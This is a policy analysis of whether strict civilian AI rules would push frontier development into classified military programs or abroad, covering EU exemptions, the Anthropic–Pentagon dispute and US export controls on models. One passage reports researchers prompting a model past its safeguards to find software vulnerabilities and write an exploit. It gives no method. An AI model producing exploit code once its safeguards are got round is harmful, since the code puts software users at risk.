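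The institute's point about timing is sound, because a spy or a malicious employee can act before a model is launched. Its account of the insider threat is weaker, since it relies heavily on researchers' nationality. The remedy would also send information to the National Security Agency, the Treasury and other federal bodies, and a classified process would decide which models qualify. The government would learn more about undisclosed models, but the public and independent researchers might not.

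Undisclosed models are not in themselves evidence of displacement. Developers need time before release to train a model to refuse harmful requests and to reduce its running costs, and they kept models in-house before any of these rules existed. But a strict rule on release could keep models in-house longer. If a regulator barred a company from selling a model, the company could still use it for its own research, without a defense contract or a foreign data center.

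### Why governments want exemptions, and what critics reply

The EU's reasons for these exemptions are partly constitutional. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of member states. It also bases the military exemption on public international law being a more suitable framework for lethal force, and the national-security exemption on the operational needs of that work and the national rules that already govern it.

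Secrecy is another reason. Cheverton warns that a public register could create a security risk even if it left out defense systems, because an adversary could learn about the commercial models those systems rely on. Governments can also appeal to command responsibility, the principle that commanders can be criminally liable for their forces' crimes if they failed to prevent them. A civilian regulator that could suspend a targeting system during an operation would share control of the weapon without sharing the commander's liability.

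Systems exempt from civilian AI law are still subject to other rules. Gambula told Besliu that procurement, certification and operational standards are mandatory in practice for European defense systems. In the United States, executive rules govern AI in national security systems. Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organization, doubted that existing checks would be enough, because military AI keeps changing and would need continuous monitoring to meet civilian requirements.

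Critics argue that the exemptions are broader than the reasons for them justify. While the EU Act was still a draft, ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) proposed an amendment to clarify the military and national-security exclusions. Civil society groups have since warned that governments could invoke national security to use intrusive AI in areas such as border management. The EU has no common definition of national security, which adds to this concern. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a precedent. She also finds the Council of Europe's exemption hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security.

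Military technology also tends to spread to other uses. Ajanovic told Besliu that authorities routinely monitor street activists with surveillance tools built to detect terrorism. The European Defence Fund has put public money into systems that could spread in this way: €18 million into FaRADAI, a project on AI for military settings where data is scarce, and €13.5 million into an AI system for handling cyber incidents on military networks. Besliu found that no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to such systems after the projects end.

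Governments' reasons for exempting military AI are stronger for its use than for its development. Command responsibility is a good reason to let a commander decide when to use a targeting system, but not to let a contractor train a powerful model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, or store the model on a poorly protected network. Secrecy does complicate oversight of development, but inspectors with security clearances could solve much of that problem. Because the EU's powers are limited, national governments would have to write the rules, but those limits don't prevent them from doing so.

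### Do exemptions insulate defense?

The displacement claim assumes that civilian rules leave exempt programs largely unaffected. Cheverton's warning about relying on exemptions challenges that assumption, and she describes several ways civilian law could affect what armed forces buy. Privacy and copyright rules could restrict the data available to train future systems. Limits on police use of AI could make surveillance tools more expensive for intelligence agencies by reducing the number of buyers. Courts could apply civil liability law to military AI outside combat, and competition law could change which suppliers exist. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) likewise concludes that the Act could still affect defense despite its military exclusion.

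These routes are plausible, but Cheverton mostly describes what could happen, not measured effects. How a civilian rule affects military models depends largely on whether it changes the model itself or only the paperwork. Schwab and colleagues summarize research on both sides. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra documents for European customers, since training is the expensive part. An army would then get the same model it would have bought without the rule. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that customizing a model for each market would cost so much that the European standard would become the global one. An exempt army would then receive those safety measures too.

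The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so any effect on defense purchases has had little time to appear. But Vogiatzoglou gives a reason to expect one, since security agencies may lack the money and staff to develop such systems without industry, and useful AI typically starts with commercial suppliers before it reaches the military.

Cheverton's argument works best for moderate rules. Because the military depends on commercial suppliers, a law that requires developers to test their models also affects the models the military buys. But if the law banned models above a certain size, the military could not buy them, and a defense ministry that wanted one would have a reason to take over the forbidden work and pay for its own.

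Defense ministries could also choose to depend less on commercial models. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that personal data in the training sets of commercial models undermines controls meant to stop military AI from spreading, and concludes that governments may need to insulate military AI from those models. A ministry that did so would lose some of the benefits of commercial development, but civilian rules would affect it much less. Its legal exemption would then provide more of the protection from those rules that Cheverton says is missing.

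## How frontier work could move into military and classified programs

A national-security exemption legally allows a developer to continue work that a civilian rule would stop, but it does not supply the chips, staff and money that displacement also requires. How hard these are to find depends on how the work moves. A company could keep training its own models under a classified contract. The government could also adapt a commercial model on its own networks or train a frontier model itself.

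| Route | Who trains the model | Main requirements | Known position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified contract | A company | Security clearances, secure computing on the scale of a training run, a customer that pays for it | Companies supply finished models to classified networks |
| Adapted commercial model | A company builds it; the company or the government modifies it | Access to a capable model, secure servers, staff who can test it | In use |
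| Government-trained model | The government | Chips, electricity, researchers and very large budgets | No public example at the frontier |

### Training under a classified contract

A classified contract would be the easiest way to continue a forbidden training run, because the developer would change customers but keep its researchers and methods. The company would, however, need cleared premises and staff. The Pentagon vetted the AI company Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A developer that applied only after a regulator had refused permission could therefore lose more than a year.

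Several leading developers have already agreed to deploy AI on the US military's classified networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of 1 May 2026 from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), announced deals with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. No strict civilian rule prompted these agreements, but they would make displacement quicker if one came later.

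The announced deals cover using AI on those networks, which is a much smaller task than training a new frontier model there. Training would need a secure data center large enough for a full training run. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, a plausible price for adapting and using existing models but a small part of the cost of new data centers. A company that could not sell the resulting model to anyone else would want the government to pay the full cost.

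A developer could keep its own safety measures under a classified contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment with safety software that OpenAI operates and updates. The company says this lets it check that the Pentagon respects its limits, but few outsiders can examine the contract. In a July letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) criticized the lack of information given to Congress and the public about how the military uses such tools.

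### Adapting a commercial model

The government can also use a modified version of a model that a company has already trained, running it on its own systems. American national-security agencies have had Claude Gov, a family of models that Anthropic built for them and supplies through partner companies, since March 2025. Anthropic modifies these models itself, but an agency or contractor with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, could do more of the modification.

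Undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California shows that a developer may see very little after delivering a model. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, alter a deployed model or shut it down. The safety monitor on Claude Gov cannot block requests, and Anthropic cannot access the risk scores it records. To change a model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. A civilian regulator that relied on Anthropic's reports would learn almost nothing about what happened after delivery.

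Adapting an existing model usually takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, so it is the most accessible route for an agency. It also moves the least frontier development, because the compute-intensive training has already happened in a commercial data center, where civilian rules apply.

If a rule stopped commercial developers from building the next generation of models, an agency could keep modifying the models it already had, but they would become outdated. It would eventually have to accept that limit, buy from abroad or pay for the training that commercial developers were forbidden to do.

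### Could the government train a frontier model itself?

Spending figures suggest that the US government's current programs are a long way from taking over frontier AI development. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in total in 2026, according to a Financial Times count after first-quarter earnings that Tom's Hardware reported. That is about 54 times the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026.

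Neither number measures spending on frontier models alone. The companies' total includes data centers that serve ordinary cloud customers, and most of the Pentagon's request was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The request also covers only one year, and later budgets may be much larger. But even ten times that request would be less than a fifth of what the four companies planned to invest.

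The Department of Energy has more relevant experience, because its national laboratories operate some of the world's largest supercomputers. Its main AI program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order required the department to connect the laboratories' computers and scientific data in one platform, use it to train scientific models, and try to demonstrate a first working version within 270 days. In December 2025 the department announced that it would invest more than $320 million in the mission, about 0.04% of the four companies' planned spending.

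In its first months the Genesis Mission produced mainly plans and partnerships. The department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA. It had also announced Solstice, a machine for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago with 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, enough for serious model training. These details date from late 2025, when Solstice was not yet running. The mission's stated purpose was scientific research, and its early plans relied on the companies that make the leading commercial models and did not include a government-built rival.

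A much larger project is possible in principle. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), the research organization Epoch AI estimated that a US national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4 and 2,000 times the threshold in New York's frontier law. Epoch AI assumed that the country would concentrate its AI computing power in one project and fund it at the Apollo program's peak rate, about 0.8% of national income.

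Apollo-scale spending, at 0.8% of current US GDP, would be around $240 billion a year. That is a third of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026, so it would not be enough to outbuild the private sector. The estimate depends at least as much on concentrating chips that companies already own or would otherwise buy. A national project of that size would absorb much of the commercial industry, unlike moving one blocked training run to a military laboratory.

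Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), doubts that the government can build its own frontier models at present. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate commentaries by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz on NSPM-11, a June 2026 presidential memorandum on national-security AI. In his commentary, Nguyen argues that the United States is a leading customer for a technology it did not design, "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". In his view, the government is responding by shaping its contracts and bringing in several competing suppliers, so that no single company becomes indispensable.

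Nguyen gives no figures for the government's capacity, and he is judging current conditions. Congress could provide more money, and a ban on commercial training would free up researchers and chips. A government program could then hire people it cannot attract today. But it would still need time to organize them, and the officials in charge would have to want a model that the civilian regulator had just prohibited.

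### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The best-documented conflict between a frontier developer and a military customer began with two contract limits that barred the use of Anthropic's Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that included these limits but was more permissive than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed, for example, analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The limits were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic its clearance and its $200 million agreement.

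In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI made possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts for AI services.

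The disagreement was partly about who would control military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions if the department called them in real time. He described this as a demand for a role in approving operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

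At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. He gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defense procurement, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The 1 May agreements then widened the choice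 of suppliers for classified work.

The government kept some dealings with Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". In April, Anthropic discussed its new Mythos model with White House officials, and according to news reports, the NSA was already deploying it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found this hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

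### Two designations and four rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March. The California case concerned section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces and the wider federal ban. The case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The rulings seem to contradict each other mostly because the challenges were divided this way.

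On 26 March (Anthropic court brief, 2026), Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and the order to federal agencies while the case continued. The government appealed. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they were unwilling to manage the Pentagon's AI supply during an active military conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

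On 27 August Lin decided most of the California case in Anthropic's favor. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the designation did not meet the terms of section 3252, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor, but it could not impose a wider penalty without legal grounds.

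The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 act refers to "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that a supplier could manipulate its product without bad intent, and that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its policy views.

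The courts also differed on whether Anthropic could enforce its limits technically. Lin treated the two limits as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Pentagon systems. The D.C. Circuit majority pointed to tasks Claude had refused and reasoned that Anthropic could enforce contractual limits through training. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited.

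Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the act did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The disagreement matters to other developers because the majority's interpretation lets the Pentagon treat a domestic company's safety restrictions as a security risk even when the company is open about them.

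Both outcomes stand for now. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the section 3252 designation and from the order to federal agencies that she found unlawful. The designation under the 2018 act remains in force, so defense contractors should still treat it as binding, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

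### Why the dispute is not a case of displacement

In this dispute, a state buyer replaced a supplier that imposed limits. It is not evidence that regulation displaces development, because Anthropic chose the limits itself and wrote them into its contracts; no civilian law or regulator required them. No training run moved into a classified program either. Anthropic continued to build models for its other customers, and the Pentagon turned to other commercial developers.

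The dispute provides some evidence of how a government behaves when it dislikes a developer's restrictions. The Pentagon looked for another supplier and threatened to compel the existing one. Both responses are much faster than building a frontier laboratory, and both are consistent with Nguyen's view that the government depends on private developers.

Outsiders without access to the classified deployments have little basis for judging how far the change of supplier weakened the limits. OpenAI's contract permits all lawful purposes, but in defending the deal the company says it also has red lines and enforces them through its safety software. Amodei, who runs a direct competitor, dismissed those protections as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published.

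Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's objections because other companies were willing to sell, but if a law banned the largest models, no American company would have one to sell. The Anthropic dispute therefore can't show how often a strict rule would displace development, and it may understate the government's incentive to take over forbidden work.

The government's power to exclude companies could also affect a developer's choice. Anthropic told the California court that reinstating the government's measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government did not rebut these estimates. A developer with that much at stake might accept a classified contract that it would otherwise refuse. Pressure from the government as a customer would then be part of the reason it accepted, even if a civilian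 rule had made the contract more attractive.

### No documented transfer of frontier training

There is no publicly documented case of a developer moving frontier training into a classified program because of a civilian rule. The known agreements show that companies and the military can work together at high levels of secrecy, but they do not show that regulation caused that cooperation.

The lack of a known case of displacement is weak evidence against it, because American rules have been light and a transfer could have been kept secret. A frontier training run would be harder to hide completely, since large chip purchases, new power connections and the departure of well-known researchers might be visible even if the model was not, but those signs would not show why the work had moved.

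## Whether frontier developers can move offshore

A developer that cannot get a classified contract, or does not want one, could try to continue forbidden work in another country. It could quickly copy a finished model to a foreign server, but to train the next one there, it would have to secure chips, electricity, engineers and money before its own government intervened.

### The comparison with offshore finance

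Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, predicted that companies would evade AI rules much as wealthy people evade taxes. People who hide money split their arrangements among several countries so that no single authority sees the whole. In Nussbaum's AI example, a firm wants to swing a neighboring country's election with false content. Its home country forbids this, so a holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from an Irish firm and runs it in a rented Brazilian data center. The data comes from a country with weak privacy law, and the profits go to Guernsey.

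He also compares AI companies with shipowners, who register vessels in Panama or Liberia under "flags of convenience" to avoid stricter safety, tax and labor rules. He reasons that software owners should find it even easier to escape regulation, because ships are enormous and easy to track.

Both comparisons fit the use of a finished model better than frontier development. The election scheme needs only an existing model. A shipowner who changes flags keeps the same ship and crew and needs little from Liberia except a registration. If a developer registered in Bermuda but kept training in Texas, a rule on training runs there could still apply to it. Nussbaum acknowledges that the most effective systems were expensive and belonged to large firms with much to lose, though he expected models to become smaller and spread. Older capabilities have become cheaper, but the leading companies' spending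 on data centers has kept growing.

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold analyze evasion as one move in a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply, evade or leave the market. If they evade, the government can extend its enforcement abroad or tolerate the evasion. A company's choice therefore depends on both the cost of compliance and how it expects the regulator to respond.

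Lancieri and colleagues describe a trade-off for governments between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation. If countries tolerate differences between their rules, companies can play them off against each other. If each country insists on its own rules, companies may have to build separate products and lose economies of scale. A common set of rules would avoid both problems, but Lancieri and colleagues think countries will struggle to agree on one while they treat AI as a matter of national security. They expect countries to protect their independence in computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate only where they benefit.

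Lancieri and colleagues' framework sorts the possible outcomes without estimating how often companies would choose each. They suggest that regulatory arbitrage may currently encourage companies to move operations into the United States, because President Trump's January 2025 executive order rescinded several of the previous administration's safety measures. Most leading developers are already there, so for now they have little regulatory reason to leave.

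### Could an American developer leave?

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* is the most detailed case that frontier developers could not move offshore. It argues that a company trying to escape the US government's leverage would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad, and that the president could block most of that without asking Congress.

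Chips are the strongest part of the argument that frontier developers would struggle to move offshore. Advanced AI chips fall under the U.S. Export Administration Regulations, and taking them out of the country counts as an export even without a sale. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier company would need millions. Those chips sit in large data centers that officials can easily monitor.

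A company could leave its old chips behind and install new ones abroad, since developers regularly replace their hardware. Redwood Research replies that Washington could threaten chipmakers' access to American equipment and software unless they cut the company off. That threat works as long as the best chips depend on American technology. China is trying to build an alternative, but the domestic chips its developers could get in mid-2026 were still worse than NVIDIA's H200, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

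The president could also invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It allows him to block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest if he identifies an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Almost any relocation would involve a foreign bank, landlord or government, so the act could stop a company from transferring money or model weights even if it left all its chips in the United States.

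This power is less certain than the control of chips, because a court might doubt that an American company's departure is a foreign threat. Redwood Research expects judges to read the foreign-threat requirement broadly. It argues that the recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs would not govern such a case, because tariffs are taxes, not prohibitions. No court has ruled on a case like this, but a relocating company might not survive long enough to win one, because it could not pay staff or suppliers from frozen accounts.

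American cloud providers and banks would face penalties for helping a developer move offshore. According to Redwood Research, Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply much of the industry's computing power and have almost all their AI data centers in the United States. Redwood found no good figures on where each developer's computation takes place. Foreign banks would be little help, since nearly every major one wants to keep its American business.

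Google could use its own cloud, but that cloud is also subject to American law. A smaller company could move its headquarters to Europe, but if it kept renting American servers, the US government would still have leverage over it.

However, a company may not need to escape all of that leverage for displacement to happen. Redwood Research asks whether a company could become independent of the US government, but displacement requires only that the work leave the reach of one particular rule. If a law covered only training runs on American soil, an American company could rent a data center in the Persian Gulf, train there and remain American. Washington could still revoke the export licenses for the chips or widen the law, but until it did, the work would continue outside the rule.

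A sudden departure would be impossible to hide, because it would involve hundreds or thousands of employees and huge transfers of money. A gradual one would be visible but harder to recognize, because a company could build each new data center abroad for ordinary reasons such as cheap electricity, subsidies or nearby customers. Redwood Research expects gradual moves to provoke a backlash too. It cites a Biden administration rule that would have made companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but that rule is no longer in force.

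Whether a frontier developer can move offshore therefore depends on whether the US government wants to stop it. Redwood Research points out that both parties treat leadership in AI as vital to national security, and that the government has bought 10% of the chipmaker Intel and pressed even close allies to follow its sanctions. It argues that a frontier company's departure would shock the public as much as Lockheed Martin moving to Canada.

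The government's record on chips is less consistent. It approved limited sales of the H200 to China. According to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures reported by S&P Global (2026), by July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Redwood Research answers that chip sales earn money for American companies, whereas a developer's departure would not. This argument is persuasive for a whole company but much less so for a foreign data center that buys its chips from NVIDIA and sends its profits to California.

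The political will to stop companies from moving offshore would also depend on who made the rule. If Congress banned a training run, it would probably want to stop companies from doing it in Dubai. If a single state banned it, a federal government that disliked the state's law might be glad to see the work leave, though the company could just move to another state.

It is harder to stop individual employees from leaving. Redwood Research accepts that they could emigrate with their own savings, but doubts they would remember enough to catch up with the companies they left. A foreign laboratory that hired them would also face the first obstacle, getting chips. Overall, Redwood Research thinks blocking a developer's departure would be easier than nationalizing it, because a president cannot seize a company without Congress.

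The argument applies only to the United States, because other governments do not have comparable control over the supply of AI chips. France or Canada could not rely on chip controls to stop developers from leaving to avoid a strict rule. A French developer could move to Texas, where the chips are already available.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to an AI model for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to exploit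 one.

After the government learned of the finding, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June. The letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same flaws.

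Anthropic had an interest in playing the danger down, but the government has published little that would settle the matter. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and that such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers at the same center tested its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Officials may have had another motive, since Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China.

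The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that particular exports need a license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Kessler said that, unlike license applications, such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

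Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on these controls, gives several reasons to doubt the letter's basis:

- In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands.
- A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would grant a power over remote access that the letter assumed the department already had.
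- The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from all of them.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, challenged the directive in court. It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge decided whether the directive was lawful.

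The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff, or to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

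By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official evaluators, and computing power for government testing and research.

Parts of the National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5, according to two anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though one of them thought the agency might keep earlier versions under existing arrangements. A US official said that the agency's red teams, which test the security of its own networks, had lost the model because their authority to use it came through Anthropic's partner program. The directive restricted only foreign nationals, so American analysts presumably lost access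 because Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone. This slightly complicates the displacement claim, which tends to assume that state programs keep whatever civilians lose.

The directive strengthens Redwood Research's case in one respect. If the Commerce Department can require a license before a foreign employee uses a model in California, it can presumably require one before the company copies the model's weights to a server abroad, which looks much more like a traditional export. A company leaving the United States might have to give up its best models as well as its chips.

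It also shows how quickly the government can act. Without a vote in Congress or a court order, the government took away a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use. Other developers noticed. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

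But the directive controlled who could use two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training others. A longer ban on foreign nationals would also have damaged the industry it was meant to protect. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad. Some are now American citizens, but the ban would still have kept many engineers away from the models they had built.

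### Europe's invitation to Anthropic

The directive led Austria to ask the European Commission to consider hosting Anthropic in the EU, a move American officials would surely have resisted. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, made the request in a letter that Austria published on 28 June (Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*). Pröll complained that the EU had been "cut off from cutting-edge innovation" overnight, according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) noted that he conceded people would doubt the move was feasible. Matthias Mieves, a German Social Democrat, had made a similar proposal after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, DW reported.

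An opinion piece in The Recursive explains why the doubters are probably right. It says that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's frontier computing power and that American companies supply around 70% of Europe's cloud market. A company that moved its offices to Vienna would still depend on American chips and servers, and Washington could stop its work by cutting off either one. Anthropic did not encourage the idea of moving. Its representative told members of the European Parliament that the company would continue to cooperate with the US government, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

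Had Anthropic accepted, it would have moved from a country with light civilian rules to one with stricter rules, and the attraction was predictable law. Developers may dislike sudden orders from a friendly government more than published duties from a demanding one, so strictness may not be the only thing that drives companies away.

Customers can switch to foreign models more easily than developers can move abroad. The day after the 12 June directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a response to the American restriction. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the directive, which could therefore have affected the advertising but not the development. Users who switched to GLM-5.2 helped a foreign rival, but they did not move any American development offshore.

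### Threatening, withholding and moving

Companies often respond to strict rules by threatening to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating there if it could not. Within days he said that it had no plans to leave. His threat concerned where OpenAI would offer its services, and the company could have carried it out without moving any training runs. Redwood Research says that companies have used relocation as a bargaining chip against regulation, though it names no example. Such a threat can sway legislators who believe it, even if the company could not carry it out.

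Companies have also withheld products. OpenAI temporarily cut off ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty, and that Google left China rather than comply with its censorship laws. These decisions limited users' access to products, but they are not evidence that development moved.

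Clear cases of developers moving development offshore are much harder to find. The best evidence comes from Chinese developers, who have moved computation abroad in response to American export controls.

### Chinese training runs abroad

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers to use NVIDIA's chips. The newspaper said the practice had grown steadily after the United States restricted sales of NVIDIA's H20 chip to China that April. Non-Chinese companies typically owned the data centers and the chips had not entered China, so renting them did not break US export rules at the time.

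There is no reliable public total for the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, only reports of individual deals. The Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases of hard drives holding training data for use on about 300 rented servers. The newspaper later traced about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to a data center in Jakarta that served a Shanghai company, INF Tech. That is about 2% of the 100,000 Blackwell chips in the US government's planned Solstice machine. Larger companies probably rented far more.

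These cases show that developers will move computation across a border when a rule makes it worthwhile, and that they can do so without moving much else. The companies kept their headquarters and most of their researchers in China. Computing had already proved easy to move in 2021, when Bitcoin miners, who need even fewer specialists, left China.

The American controls, however, limited the supply of chips and did not regulate safety. Chinese developers got better hardware by training in Malaysia, whereas an American developer that moved abroad to escape a safety rule would usually give up better hardware at home. The Chinese companies were also avoiding a foreign government's rule, and their own government tolerated it. An American company would be avoiding its own government's rule, and that government can cut off its chips, freeze its bank accounts and jail its executives. The Malaysian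 and Indonesian cases are therefore good evidence that training can move, but much weaker evidence that American companies would or could move it to escape a domestic law.

### Laws that apply wherever a company trains

A rule tied to market access reduces the incentive to move, because it still applies to a company that relocates but keeps selling in that market. The EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the provider has its offices. A developer that moved its training from Paris to Dubai would pay for the move and still have the same duties when it offered the model to customers in Paris.

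Some companies go further and apply a strict market's rules everywhere, because one product is cheaper to make than two. Political scientists call this the California effect or the Brussels effect. Apple, for example, adopted the USB-C charging port worldwide after the EU required it. *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (Josephson, 2022) asks whether Californian AI rules would spread in this way and gives a rough probability for each of three kinds of rule.

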